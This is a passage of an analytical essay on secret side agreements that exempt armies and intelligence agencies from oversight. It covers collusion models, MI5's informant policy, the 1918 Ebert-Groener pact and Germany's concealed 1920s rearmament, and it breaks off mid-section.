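# Undisclosed side agreements that exempt powerful actors from oversight: forms, motives and detection

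## What counts as a side agreement that exempts a body from oversight

A side agreement is a written or spoken understanding that changes how public rules apply and is kept secret from the people who enforce or rely on those rules. The agreements covered here exempt a powerful body, usually an army or an intelligence agency, from some of the oversight the law provides for. Elected officials and their appointees have made such agreements in young democracies where leaders feared their generals, but also in old democracies without that fear. Since 2025, similar questions have come up about the terms on which the US government deals with the companies that train the most capable AI models.

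In accounting, a side agreement might be a private letter that lets a customer return goods the company has booked as sold. The invoice is genuine, but an auditor who sees only the invoice will misjudge the company's income. *AS 2401*, the fraud standard of the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, therefore suggests that auditors confirm the terms of certain risky transactions, including any "undisclosed written or oral side agreements" they have reason to suspect. In government, a side agreement might exempt the army from a published statute. The statute stays in force, so a member of parliament who reads it will misjudge what the army has to do.

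### The three parties

Every agreement of this kind is between an official with authority, such as a minister, president or senior appointee, and a subordinate body, meaning an organisation that by law answers to elected officials. The official could apply a rule to the body but agrees not to. Nobody tells the overseer, which is the parliament, court, auditor or public that has a right to check the body.

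A side agreement must have all three elements. An army that hides its accounts from both the minister and parliament is disobeying, and has no agreement with the minister. An exemption that the minister announces to parliament is a policy, not a side agreement. A secret promise to a foreign state is diplomacy, because the foreign state never answered to the minister.

Economists have a model with nearly the same structure. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes organisations in which an agent does the work for a principal, and a supervisor between them can see things about the agent that the principal cannot. Its examples include a government, its defence department and a contractor, and also voters, their government and a regulated firm. If the supervisor and the agent can trade favours without the principal seeing, the supervisor's reports lose much of their value, and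 in the simplest version of the model they become worthless. Here the overseer is the principal, the official is the supervisor and the army is the agent.

*Two types of collusion in a model of hierarchical agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a second kind of collusion to the standard one. In the standard kind, the supervisor investigates the agent and misreports what they find. In the second, the agent rewards the supervisor for not investigating. Exemptions from oversight are mostly of the second kind, since nobody has investigated and the minister therefore has no findings to misreport. Armies fit this framework imperfectly in one respect, because Tirole's agents can shirk but cannot overthrow the principal.

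### Civilian control and its instruments

For armies, the rule at stake is civilian control, under which elected officials, not officers, decide what the armed forces do, what they spend and what they answer for. In the strict form that the historian Richard Kohn sets out in *An Essay on Civilian Control of the Military* (1997), civilians make or approve every government decision about security, and officers hold only the powers that civilians have delegated to them. Practice is looser. Kohn calls civilian control a process and would measure it by how much influence civilians and officers each have over actual decisions.

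*Beyond the fallacy of coup-ism*, an article on civil-military relations in new democracies, likewise defines civilian control as a distribution of decision-making power. It criticises researchers for focusing on coups and overlooking the quieter ways in which officers limit elected leaders. A side agreement is one of these ways, since it shifts some decision-making power to officers without a coup.

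Civilians exercise control through a handful of ordinary instruments, and a private promise can disable any of them.

| Instrument | What it gives civilians | What a side agreement can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Elected leaders decide on operations and strategy | Leave certain deployments to the officers |
| Budget | Legislators vote the money after the army has justified its request | Feed the army from a fund outside the budget |
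| Appointments | Ministers promote and dismiss senior officers | Promise the general staff its own choice of commanders |
| Courts | Judges punish officers who break the law | Keep cases from ever reaching a prosecutor |
| Parliamentary inquiry | Committees investigate mistakes and wrongdoing | Let the body hold back files or witnesses |

Command can be a misleading sign of civilian control, though it is the one people think of first. Kohn insists that an army must be subordinate to the whole structure of government, including the legislature and courts, and warns that officers can learn to play one civilian authority off against another. So a general may obey the minister's every order while civilian control weakens, if the minister has agreed in return to keep parliament and the judges away.

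Intelligence agencies are overseen through much the same instruments as an army. A private company is not, because no minister commands it or appoints its directors. It does answer to regulators and to the terms of its public contracts, and an official can quietly relax those controls too, but the comparison with an army has to be argued case by case.

### The forms such agreements take

Five forms recur, and they differ mainly in what they leave behind for anyone to find.

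- A spoken understanding may leave nothing except memories. Friedrich Ebert, the head of Germany's new government in November 1918, and General Wilhelm Groener reached theirs by telephone, according to Groener.
- Two agencies can exchange a memorandum and file it. In 1954 the CIA's general counsel wrote down an understanding with the Justice Department that let the agency keep some crimes by its own people from prosecutors, as the House Committee on Government Operations recounted in *Justice Department Handling of Cases Involving Classified Data* (1979).
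- A secret law, or a secret annex to a public one, has full legal form and no readers. Chile's copper law of 1958 sent part of the country's copper revenue straight to the armed forces, and, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the full text stayed secret until 2016.
- Forbearance requires no new text, because the official simply does not apply a rule that remains in force. For decades MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, let its informants commit crimes under a policy that prosecutors had not seen.
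- Contract terms can do the same work when a ministry publishes the existence and price of a contract and withholds the clauses that say which of its usual conditions the supplier may ignore. The Pentagon's contracts with AI developers raise this possibility.

*Forbearance* (Holland 2016) defines forbearance as "the intentional and revocable nonenforcement of law". This excludes a state too poor to send inspectors, because it cannot enforce the law, and a parliament that repeals the law, because nobody can quickly withdraw the leniency. Revocability gives the official leverage over the body that benefits, which makes forbearance useful as one side of a bargain. Holland studies politicians who withhold sanctions to win votes or rents, and much of this happens openly. It becomes a side agreement only when the official hides it from an overseer.

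The forms also overlap, and how an agreement is classified depends partly on which documents have surfaced so far. Time magazine described the 1954 CIA arrangement as an oral deal that nobody had confirmed in writing. A former Justice Department official testified to the House committee that the department saw it as a pattern of understanding, not a signed agreement. The committee's 1979 report summarized that testimony alongside the CIA's memoranda.

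### What falls outside

Ministers constantly delegate to officers, and according to Kohn they have to, because war has become too complicated for amateurs to run. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that officers who have autonomy within their own profession will stay out of politics. Kohn replies that the more autonomy officers have, the less control civilians actually exercise. Parliament can debate how much to delegate because everyone can see the delegation. Cases are harder to classify when the delegation is implicit, which Kohn allows it can be. A minister who never asks about some matter has arguably delegated it. This is open delegation if parliament can see that the minister never asks, but it is a side agreement if the minister has promised the generals not to ask and hasn't disclosed the promise.

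A published constitution can restrict oversight much more than any minister can. Myanmar's 2008 constitution reserves a quarter of the seats in parliament for the military. Political scientists call an area of policy a reserved domain when elected officials leave it to the armed forces or another unelected body. A clause like Myanmar's probably weakens civilian control more than most secret memoranda could, but citizens can read it and campaign against it. Secret agreements can also create reserved domains, without voters knowing what they would have to campaign against.

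Classified programmes are harder to place. Congress governs many of them through classified annexes to its public bills and reports. Dakota Rudesill, a legal scholar writing for Lawfare, counts these annexes as a form of "secret law", meaning unpublished legal authorities that require compliance. *ODNI*, a post from the Federation of American Scientists, says that most of the annexes to intelligence bills lack the force of law, but quotes a committee staff member who considered them binding in practice and described them as secret text that Congress approves. Because Congress approves them, they fall outside the definition with respect to congressional oversight. The public cannot read the annexes, but it can know that they exist and which committees see them. An agreement between the agency and the White House to leave something out of what they send to the committee would meet the definition.

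Side agreements also differ from bribery, usually in who benefits. When a general bribes a minister to look away, the minister gains privately. In a side agreement, the official usually gains something for the government or for a policy, such as quiet streets, loyal troops or an operation that stays secret. SIPRI observes that governments have used off-budget military money to secure the political support of their armed forces. This resembles a purchase, but no individual has to profit personally. Tirole gives a practical reason why hidden favours seldom take the form of cash. Money is good evidence of collusion, while a job for a retired official or a year without strikes at a state firm always has an innocent explanation. The job for a retired official is a borderline case, and some agreements will be both bribes and side agreements.

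### Three questions

The test for every case from 1918 to 2026 is therefore whether the arrangement suspends a rule, for whom it does so, and whom its makers did not tell.

The last question needs the most care because "secret" covers very different situations. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010) builds on the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele's distinction between shallow secrets, where outsiders know that someone is withholding something, and deep secrets, where they don't know there is anything to ask about. Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree and measures it by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. The sorts of people can matter more than the number. In Pozen's example, a CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister is safe among intelligence officers with similar training and loyalties, but a handful of Justice Department lawyers might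 be enough to stop it because their job is to enforce the law. Chile's copper law was a fairly shallow secret, since Chileans argued about it from 1990 onwards without being able to read it.

How deep a secret is also depends on how one describes it, as Pozen admits. Everyone expects ministers to do favours for armies, but they may still be surprised to learn that a particular minister promised a particular general immunity from a particular court. The test works only when the secret is described at the level of detail an overseer would have needed to act.

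MI5's policy on informants is a difficult case for these questions. Privacy International's *A secret MI5 policy that enables crime in the UK*, written by one of the organisations that took the government to court, dates the policy at least to the early 1990s and finds signs of earlier versions from the 1960s. The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes crime in England and Wales, received a copy only in September 2012. The Irish Times' *MI5 can authorise agents to commit crimes, tribunal told* reports that the policy had no oversight until 2012, when Prime Minister David Cameron asked the intelligence services commissioner to keep it under review. According to Privacy International, Cameron also asked the commissioner not to comment on whether the policy was legal or whether particular cases should go to prosecutors.

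It is debatable whether the policy suspended a rule. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Press Summary* (2019) quotes MI5's guidelines, under which an authorisation gives no immunity from prosecution, but MI5 may use it to argue to prosecutors that a prosecution would not be in the public interest. The Tribunal held, by three judges to two, that MI5 had an implied power to run the policy, and the majority stressed that it could not exempt anyone from the criminal law. Privacy International answers that MI5 made no attempt to tell police or prosecutors about its authorisations. On that account, the criminal law stayed in force, but prosecutors could not bring cases over crimes they never heard about.

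The policy benefited informants and the officers who ran them. Prosecutors did not know of it until 2012 at the earliest, and the public did not until 2018. It is less clear that there was an agreement for the whole period, since MI5 wrote the procedure itself and the earliest evidence of a prime minister's part in it is Cameron's letter. The tribunal's ruling does not settle whether the policy counts as a side agreement, because people can hide a lawful arrangement from those entitled to check it.

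### Why the cases follow the evidence

The public learned of the MI5 policy because government lawyers in a different lawsuit accidentally revealed that the prime minister had issued three directions about oversight of the intelligence agencies, when outsiders knew of only two. Without that mistake, the policy might well still be secret, and nobody could cite it as an example.

Research on side agreements suffers from selection bias because it can only cover the agreements that came to light, which are unlikely to resemble the rest. By Pozen's reasoning, each additional person who knows a secret is another possible leak and another source of messages from which an outsider can work it out. The known cases therefore probably include too many agreements that involved a lot of people and paperwork, and too few that two people made in a private conversation. Legal tools for finding records do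 little to correct this. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency withholds them, but, as Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010) points out, it is hard to request information that one does not know exists.

A list of exposed agreements therefore cannot show that such agreements are usually discovered, or how long the typical one lasts. Nor can it show that they usually end badly, because a bad ending is one of the things that brings in investigators. Tirole adds that organisations that fear collusion impose rigid rules on their supervisors in advance, so observed collusion understates the harm done by the threat of it.

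The historical cases that follow are therefore grouped by the kind of evidence that exposed them, because each kind has a different weakness. A participant who describes a deal years later knows what the two sides said but has a reputation to protect. Journalists and opposition deputies usually discover the activity that an agreement protected and have to guess who consented to it. Documents establish the wording of an agreement but seldom prove that anyone kept to it. Conduct is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence, because a government that never prosecutes its generals may have promised not to, or may simply be afraid of them.

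## A participant's testimony: the German army agreement of 1918

Almost everything known about the German army agreement of November 1918 comes from General Wilhelm Groener, one of the two men who made it. On the night of 10 November he telephoned Friedrich Ebert, who had been head of the government for a day, and offered him the army's support. Ebert left no account of the conversation. Groener described it in a Munich courtroom in 1925 and again in memoirs published in 1957, eighteen years after his death.

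### Ebert and Groener in November 1918

By late October 1918 Germany had lost the war. Naval crews at Kiel mutinied when their commanders ordered the fleet out for a last battle, and within days workers and soldiers in much of the country had elected councils that claimed local power. On 9 November, as strikers marched through Berlin, the chancellor, Prince Max of Baden, announced the Kaiser's abdication before the Kaiser had agreed to it. He also handed his own office to Ebert, who led the Majority Social Democrats, the more moderate of two socialist parties. The next day the Berlin councils approved a provisional cabinet, the Council of People's Deputies, with three members each from Ebert's party and the other socialist party, the Independent Social Democrats.

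Ebert wanted to hold elections for a national assembly. He feared that a radical minority would seize power first, as the Bolsheviks had done in Russia a year earlier, and he had few troops he could count on to prevent it.

Groener worried most about the officer corps. Two weeks earlier he had replaced Erich Ludendorff as First Quartermaster General, which made him deputy to Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg and the leading political mind of the Supreme Army Command. Soldiers' councils were taking over the garrisons at home, and he wanted to keep them from taking over the field army too. He had advised Hindenburg against using arms to fight the revolution because he expected the troops to fail. An essay in APuZ (1961), a German journal of politics and contemporary history, supports his judgment, describing the soldiers at the front as no less exhausted than the munitions workers in Berlin.

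The law gave the two men little guidance. Hürten (1977), in *Zwischen Revolution und Kapp-Putsch*, an edition of army documents from these months, explains that constitutional amendments of 26 October had just made the chancellor and the war ministers answerable to parliament for the army's administration and for officers' appointments. The daily work of the Supreme Army Command stayed outside parliament's control. On 22 October, nineteen days before the telephone call, Ebert had told parliament that all powers of military command should come under the responsibility of the chancellor and the deputies. Then the Kaiser, who had held those powers, disappeared, and according to Hürten officers and politicians bridged or covered up the legal gap by cooperating.

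### The terms

Groener rang from army headquarters at Spa in Belgium, on a secret line that Ebert had not known about. In the version usually told, he offered the loyalty of the armed forces and, in return, asked Ebert to fight Bolshevism, quickly end the soldiers' councils, give officers sole authority over their men, call a national assembly and restore law and order. Ebert, who had just come from a stormy meeting with the councils, thanked him. From then on the two men talked most nights between eleven and one.

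Ebert gave up nothing by agreeing to much of this list, since a national assembly and public order were already part of his own programme. His real concessions concerned officers and soldiers' councils, and the sources disagree about these.

Two documents from December 1918 are closer to the event than Groener's testimony. Both went out in Hindenburg's name, and Groener quoted them in the part of his memoirs published in English as *Wilhelm Groener on the Ebert-Groener Pact* (1957). The first is a letter to Ebert, which Groener drafted and later dated to 8 December. In it Hindenburg wrote that he had joined forces with Ebert to save the nation from collapse, and asked for a government decree giving the military authorities sole command and restoring officers' full status as superiors, including the salute. The decree should also remove the soldiers' councils from the units, apart from a few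 representatives who could report on the men's mood but have no part in command.

The second document is an order to the army's high commands from about ten days later. In it, Hindenburg assured them that the army remained loyal to Ebert's government and said he expected the government to keep "the commitments it has made" on the army's continued existence and on the powers of the soldiers' representatives.

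The letter makes it hard to believe that Ebert had conceded everything on 10 November. Four weeks after the call, Hindenburg was still asking for the authority over the men that Ebert had supposedly granted by telephone. Either Ebert's promise was vaguer than later accounts suggest, or he had not kept it. The order is better evidence that the government had made some commitment, although it too is the army's account of what the government had promised.

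Groener's courtroom evidence survives in a report that a Munich newspaper printed after the trial. *Jude und Demokrat* (1998), the posthumous memoirs of Max Hirschberg, the lawyer who cross-examined Groener, quotes the report at length. In the quoted passages, Groener described the aims of 10 November as an orderly government, troops to support it and a national assembly as soon as possible, but he mentioned no promise that the army would be independent. *Comrades and Generals unite! The Ebert-Groener pact*, the Deutschlandmuseum's short account for visitors, includes the army's independence among the terms.

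| Source | What the army offered | What Ebert offered | Independence for the army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindenburg's letter, December 1918 | The officer corps at the government's disposal | Nothing specific yet; Hindenburg asks for a decree | Freedom from soldiers' councils |
| Hindenburg's order, December 1918 | Loyalty to Ebert's government | Commitments on the army's existence and on the powers of soldiers' representatives | Freedom from soldiers' councils, within agreed guidelines |
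| Groener's evidence, 1925, in Hirschberg | Troops to support the government | Consent to a march on Berlin | No such term |
| Hürten, 1977 | A field army that still functioned | The cabinet's authority as a shield against further revolution in the ranks | Still undecided in December 1918 |
| Deutschlandmuseum | Suppression of any attempt at revolution | The army's independence | An explicit term |

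Part of the disagreement comes from the word "independence", which can mean officers' authority within the army or the army's freedom from civilian control. Hindenburg's letter was about discipline inside the army. He called the army an instrument of power in the hands of the government, and a minister who granted all he asked could still have dismissed generals and made them justify their spending to parliament. His first provision is ambiguous, since "solely" could exclude a minister as well as a soldiers' council. But neither the documents from 1918 nor the quoted testimony shows Ebert promising that the army need not answer to the government or to parliament. That promise appears in later summaries, whose writers knew how the army behaved in the 1920s.

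### The march on Berlin

The first joint project was a plan to bring ten divisions into Berlin. Groener told the Munich court that its purpose was to take power from the workers' and soldiers' councils in Berlin. The programme provided for "cleansing" the city and disarming the Spartacists, the far-left group that soon afterwards founded the Communist Party. Groener said that Ebert had discussed and approved it.

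Opponents on the left suspected what was coming and demanded that the troops enter without ammunition. Groener attributed this demand to the Independents in court, but to the executive committee of the Berlin councils in his memoirs. Ebert insisted on live ammunition, and Hindenburg's letter strengthened his resolve.

The divisions began to march in on 10 December and achieved nothing. Groener blamed the Berlin authorities, including Ebert, for being confused and unable to bring themselves to act while the troops were still reliable. The men wanted to be home for Christmas, and most of them left. *Frontschweine and Revolution*, a dissertation on the front-line soldiers, attributes the collapse of the army's plan for Berlin to this mass departure. Meanwhile, Groener wrote, he had returned to an earlier idea of raising a volunteer force and was secretly working out the plan in agreement with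 Ebert.

These plans fit the definition of a side agreement better than the telephone call does. Ebert headed a government that owed its mandate to the councils, but he was preparing with the generals to disarm some of the councils' supporters and end the councils' power in the capital. Groener gave no sign that Ebert had told the councils about the plans.

### The Hamburg Points

Delegates from councils all over Germany met in Berlin from 16 to 20 December. Hürten describes this congress as a provisional sovereign whose authority even the cabinet could not dispute. On 18 December it adopted, by an overwhelming majority, a programme for the army known as the Hamburg Points. Soldiers would elect their own leaders, and soldiers' councils would take over discipline. Supreme command would belong to the People's Deputies. The programme would abolish badges of rank and, when off duty, the obligation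 to defer to officers and the right to carry weapons. A people's militia would eventually replace the old army. The congress wanted all this to take effect at once.

Until then it had been hard to say which rule the agreement suspended. The highest authority in the country had now set a rule that contradicted nearly everything Hindenburg had asked for ten days earlier.

Groener wrote that he had to remind Ebert forcefully of "the conditions of our alliance" only twice, and that this was the first time. Hindenburg sent a telegram threatening that he and Groener would resign if a government were formed on the basis of the resolution. That evening Groener told Ebert by telephone that the military leadership would stand or fall on the issue, and Ebert asked him to come to Berlin. Hindenburg also sent the high commands an order refusing to recognise the resolution, saying that only a national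 assembly of the whole people could decide such a change.

On 20 December the cabinet met the Central Council, which the congress had appointed to supervise the government on its behalf, and the two bodies agreed that the Hamburg Points would apply only once a later regulation had spelled them out. The Independents agreed with visible reluctance. Ebert did not reject the points, and the congress's own representatives accepted the delay in a recorded meeting. By contrast, Groener's account does not suggest that the Central Council knew about Ebert's private commitments to him.

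The regulation came on 19 January 1919, the day Germans elected the national assembly. According to Hürten, it put the Hamburg Points into practice in a way that weakened the soldiers' councils more than it secured them.

Groener's story of a bargain would explain this outcome, but so would several other things. Every member of the Central Council belonged to Ebert's party. The Independents left the cabinet at the end of December, after the Central Council declined to condemn a failed attack on mutinous sailors in Berlin. An armed rising in the capital followed, and the government wanted troops in the east to stop Poland from settling the future border by force. Hürten attributes the officers' success to a series of unforeseeable events and to the personal preference of Ebert and some of his colleagues for working with the officers. A government with those preferences and problems might have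 diluted the Hamburg Points without having promised anyone it would.

### Troops against the left, and the Kapp putsch

Ebert was at first a hesitant partner. On 23 December sailors of the People's Navy Division held him in the chancellery. When soldiers came to free him, he forbade them to shoot, an order Groener says they found incomprehensible. That night he and his party colleagues in the cabinet ordered the army to attack the sailors. The attack broke down on Christmas Eve when crowds of workers, with women and children among them, pushed through the cordons.

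The January rising changed this. Gustav Noske, who had taken charge of military affairs for the cabinet, relied increasingly on officer-led volunteer units, many of them newly formed Freikorps. Members of one such unit murdered the Spartacist leaders Karl Liebknecht and Rosa Luxemburg on 15 January. In the spring, troops mainly from Prussia and Württemberg crushed a council republic in Munich. Hürten writes that when the national assembly passed a law on a provisional army on 6 March 1919, it was recognising a fact it could no longer change.

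Some of the army's autonomy came from published law and needed no secret agreement. Article 48 of the new constitution let the president use the armed forces to restore order. In August 1919 Groener wrote to Hindenburg with satisfaction that a decree prepared under it would give the army minister powers that could be called dictatorial. According to Hürten, these repeated grants of emergency power led the army to believe that the country's fate ultimately lay in its own hands.

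In March 1920 some of the same troops, facing dissolution under the peace treaty, backed a coup against the government by the politician Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz. The army under General Hans von Seeckt refused to help the government. If the army's side of the bargain was loyalty to Ebert, who was by now president, it did not keep it. But Groener and Hindenburg had both left in 1919, the Supreme Army Command no longer existed, and Seeckt is not known to have promised Ebert anything.

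Afterwards Noske lost his post and Seeckt became head of the army. The new minister, Otto Gessler, was content with the modest role Seeckt left him. Hürten treats this change as the failure of Noske's attempt to bring the army into the republic, and as the start of the army's dominant position at a distance from parliament. On this reading, the independence that let the army hide its rearmament later in the decade dates more from 1920 than from the telephone call.

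### The Munich trial of 1925

The agreement became public through a libel case over the claim that the German army had been "stabbed in the back". Hindenburg had made that claim to a parliamentary inquiry in November 1919, in a statement reproduced in German History in Documents and Images. Nationalists blamed the socialists and the revolution for the defeat. In April and May 1924, shortly before a general election, Nikolaus Cossmann, editor of the monthly *Süddeutsche Monatshefte*, published two issues on this theme. The Social Democratic *Münchener Post* replied with seven articles accusing him of falsifying history, and Cossmann sued its editor, Martin Gruber, for libel.

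The trial ran through October and November 1925. Fahrenwaldt (2021), in *The Reception of Erich Ludendorff's Memoirs*, counts forty journalists in the courtroom, some from foreign papers. The court had to decide whether Cossmann had falsified the causes of the defeat, which it could do without knowing about the telephone line.

Groener also described a meeting on 6 November 1918 at which Ebert, hoping to prevent a revolution, proposed that the Kaiser abdicate and that one of his younger sons become regent. He then told the court about the alliance, the nightly calls and the ten divisions. Hirschberg, who represented Gruber, wrote that nobody had expected these revelations and that he had brought them out unintentionally. They appalled him as a socialist, but they helped his client, because a party leader who had tried to save the monarchy and then allied himself with Hindenburg had hardly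 stabbed the army in the back.

The party leadership in Berlin was dismayed too. It told Erhard Auer, the Social Democrats' leader in Munich, not to publish the trial reports as a book. Auer ignored this, and Groener's words are still available because the newspaper published them in a 560-page edition. The wider public seems to have cared less. When Hirschberg read his press cuttings after the trial, he found no very strong reaction to the disclosures.

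### What Groener's account can prove

Hirschberg could never establish why Groener, a retired general, had spoken. Parts of the story suited Groener. It credited him with holding a defeated army together and helping a weak government survive, and it presented the alliance as his own idea, to which Hindenburg had reluctantly agreed. That was useful protection in 1925, when Hindenburg was president and many on the right despised any officer who had worked with socialists. Loyalty to Ebert, his former partner, may also have played a part, since Groener praised Ebert's patriotism and said he had defended him wherever he was attacked. Groener became defence minister in 1928 (Vogelsang 1954), but no evidence connects that appointment with his testimony.

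Ebert could not answer Groener because he had died on 28 February 1925 (Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, *Friedrich Ebert als Reichspräsident (1919–1925)*, 2005), about eight months before Groener took the stand.

Other evidence confirms parts of the story. The December letter and order were written at the time, though both came from Groener's own headquarters. The divisions did march into Berlin, and historians have published documents on the plans behind the march. The minutes of the cabinet and Central Council record the postponement of the Hamburg Points. This evidence makes it very likely that Ebert and Groener had an understanding and that both knew roughly what it required.

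Groener's testimony does not establish the words spoken on 10 November. A participant looking back after seven years can easily turn several weeks of talks into a single bargain with clear terms, especially once everyone knows what followed. Groener could also be wrong under oath. He told the court that without the revolution the army could have held out for a time behind the Rhine, then conceded Hirschberg's point that an undefended Bavarian border would have exposed its flank. But that was an error of strategic judgement, which is little guide to his memory for conversations. He wrote the fuller account in his memoirs with the files of the Supreme Army Command to hand, and those files, as Hürten notes, are no longer available. Historians can compare Groener's accounts with one another, but they have no second witness to the call.

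The Social Democrats' attempt to stop Auer's book is weak evidence for Groener's account. If party leaders had thought the story false, they would have had reason to deny it publicly. But if they found it embarrassing, they would have wanted to suppress it even if some details were wrong.

### Was there a pact?

Historians have argued more about what the two men's understanding did to the republic than about whether they talked. In *Die Revolution von 1918/19 in der deutschen Geschichtsschreibung*, Niess (2013) traces the revolution's reputation over nearly a century. Some writers saw it as treason against the army, others as the event that kept Bolshevism out of Germany, and others as a missed chance for democracy. These views lead to different judgments of the agreement. Ebert made a fair exchange for protection if Bolshevism was close, but he helped to prevent a more democratic army if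 one was possible.

Karl Dietrich Erdmann made the first case in 1955, arguing, in Hürten's summary, that the People's Deputies could build the republic either with the Spartacists or with conservative groups such as the officer corps. Ebert's defenders can add that the armistice obliged Germany to bring its troops home quickly, and that the new government had no staff of its own to organise the retreat and demobilisation of a mass army. It also had no other dependable force. Troops under soldiers' councils and elected leaders helped put down the January rising, but Hürten finds that the government could not control the conditions on which their loyalty depended, and that only regular units had the command structure to occupy and hold a city the size of Berlin.

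Ebert's defenders can also point out that he used the time he gained to hold free elections within ten weeks, and that the parties committed to parliamentary democracy won a solid majority. An elected assembly then legislated for the army in public. The Supreme Army Command had escaped parliament's reach even after the October reforms, so its offer to put itself at the disposal of a civilian head of government was in some ways a step towards civilian control. Ebert seems to have believed that the army would really be at his disposal. The cooperation itself was not secret either. In late December the Independents openly demanded that the government stop relying on the generals, so they knew about the relationship even if they did not know about the calls.

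Others were responsible for much of what went wrong later. The peace treaty fixed the size of the army and made it a force of long-serving professionals, and Seeckt and Gessler shaped its relations with parliament after 1920. In *Die Rezeption Friedrich Eberts im Wandel*, Grebing complains about critics who blame Ebert for everything that failed and lecture him on how he should have acted.

A 1956 Berlin dissertation by Sauer first argued the opposing view, that the government had missed real opportunities in military policy. Later work on the councils cast doubt on Erdmann's claim that the government had to choose between Spartacists and officers. The congress that adopted the Hamburg Points was not a Spartacist gathering. Majority Social Democrats voted for the points too, though Groener thought they did so because they had let themselves be intimidated. Many delegates who wanted to break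 the officers' power were therefore Ebert's own supporters, and he could have tried to build a republican force around them. *Frontschweine and Revolution* concludes that using the Freikorps split the left and poisoned politics in the republic's early years.

The critics' best argument may be that the generals were weak. In mid-December the Supreme Army Command's troops were going home, its Berlin plan had failed, and its influence after demobilisation was uncertain. Hindenburg and Groener threatened to resign when they had few reliable soldiers left. Ebert could probably have asked for more, such as a civilian with real authority at headquarters. The cabinet's representatives there could only advise and report and, unlike their counterparts at the war ministry, could not countersign orders.

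The claim that Ebert and Groener made a pact to create a state within the state is weak, because the sources closest to the event contain no such promise and the army gained much of its independence later and by other means. Ebert's decision to keep the understanding from the Central Council is harder to defend. Its members could be more critical of the generals than his cabinet colleagues were. When they agreed on 20 December to postpone the Hamburg Points, they did not know what he had already promised Groener. They might have agreed even if they had known, but they would at least have had a reason to demand something in return.

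## Exposure by press and parliament: Germany's secret rearmament in the 1920s

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned submarines and military aircraft. During the 1920s Germany's armed forces, the Reichswehr, broke these limits with the consent of several ministers and without telling the Reichstag, the national parliament. Reporters and deputies uncovered parts of the secret rearmament in 1926 and 1927.

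### What the army and navy hid

The army did some of its forbidden work in the Soviet Union. The aircraft maker Junkers agreed with the Soviet government to build warplanes there, and German officers travelled to Russia on false passports, according to Frank McDonough's *The Weimar Years*, excerpted in Far Outliers' *Russo-German Rearmament, 1926* (2024). In September 1926, three Soviet freighters delivered more than 300,000 Soviet artillery shells that the army command had ordered in 1923, according to Bergien's *Staat im Staate* (2008).

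Inside Germany, the army built an illegal reserve, consisting of a militia on the eastern border and a training and recruitment organisation elsewhere. It hid surplus weapons in barns, attics and church towers. Until 1927, donations from industry and from landowners east of the Elbe paid part of the cost, which kept that part out of the budget the Reichstag voted on.

From early 1923 Captain Walther Lohmann, who ran the navy's transport division, controlled a secret naval fund. According to *The Lohmann Affair*, a CIA historical study released in 1993, its main source was the sale of warships and submarines that the Allies had ordered Germany to scrap, which raised $25 million or more. About $2.5 million more came from money that the Reichstag had voted during the French occupation of the Ruhr. Lohmann subsidised a submarine design office in the Netherlands, arranged for a submarine to be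 built in Spain, and paid for prototype warplanes and a flying service that trained naval officers.

### Which ministers consented

Historians long described the secret rearmament as the work of a "state within the state" that armed itself against the wishes of republican politicians. The memoirs of leading Social Democrats supported that view. Bergien challenged it with files from the border province of Posen-West Prussia, whose governor, Friedrich von Bülow, had kept records of his dealings with the army as if they were routine business. Most other governors more or less followed an instruction to put nothing in writing.

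That instruction came from Carl Severing, the Social Democratic interior minister of Prussia, Germany's largest state. Kurt von Schleicher, an army officer, testified to a Reichstag committee in 1927 that Severing had told his governors in 1923 that "if you write, it is already betrayed". Schleicher had an interest in sharing the blame, but Bülow's files show independently that Severing was involved.

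In June 1923, after months of negotiation, Severing and the defence minister, Otto Gessler, agreed on secret guidelines for the reserve. Prussian officials would cooperate closely with the army. In return, the army would keep its surplus weapons on its own property, stop recruiting short-term volunteers and end its cooperation with right-wing paramilitary groups. Severing was willing to help hide the reserve in order to bring it under some civilian influence. The guidelines meet the definition of a side agreement because two ministers accepted breaches of a public treaty and kept this from parliament.

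The guidelines were vague, and Gessler had resisted anything more precise. Governors and regional commanders filled in the details, generally in the army's favour. The agreement for Pomerania stated outright that border defence required measures beyond the guidelines. Severing then refused to approve what his governors had signed. His ministry told Bülow by telephone in January 1924 that the governor bore personal responsibility for the agreement. Two years later, an army officer asked why Severing was holding back, and Bülow noted that the minister "does not want to compromise himself".

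The Allied inspectors were a real concern, and defenders of the secrecy could say that it was aimed at them and that parliament was left uninformed only because it debated in public. In the week the Soviet shipments became public, Foreign Minister Gustav Stresemann was in Geneva negotiating an end to the inspections. But concern about the inspectors hardly explains Severing's caution, because they would have objected to the reserve with or without his signature. Bergien thinks he was worried about left-wing voters and newspapers, which were already attacking him over the army.

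The two ministers had consented to a reserve, but some of what the army did was plain disobedience. The general who signed the Pomeranian agreement refused for years to show the governor the names of the army's civilian employees there, although the agreement entitled him to see them. Many garrisons kept working with the Stahlhelm, a right-wing veterans' league.

Their consent to the Soviet arrangements is less well documented. Hans von Seeckt, the head of the army until the autumn of 1926, approved the Junkers plans. Severing knew of at least one shipment of shells, because he gave orders to protect it.

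### The Soviet shells, December 1926

Pacifist groups had been publishing well-researched memoranda on the army's secret activities since 1925. The leak about the shells came from Paul Fenner, the police chief in the Baltic port of Stettin, where one of the freighters unloaded. Severing had asked Fenner to shield the delivery, but Fenner passed information to the Social Democratic press. Dockers had also seen the shells, and admitted they had been paid extra to keep quiet.

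On 3 December 1926 the Manchester Guardian published a report by its Berlin correspondent, Frederick Voigt, on the cargoes, the Junkers agreement and plans for poison gas plants in the Soviet Union. A second article on 6 December described a Junkers factory in Moscow that was meant to build a hundred aircraft for Germany. Voigt had obtained details of the Junkers plans, and his reports seem to have drawn on a company memorandum. *Seeckt's Red Reichswehr*, a far-left polemic of the time, complained that this memorandum had been available for nine months. The Spectator (1926) also remarked that British newspapers had for months been printing facts that the German public had evidently not been given.

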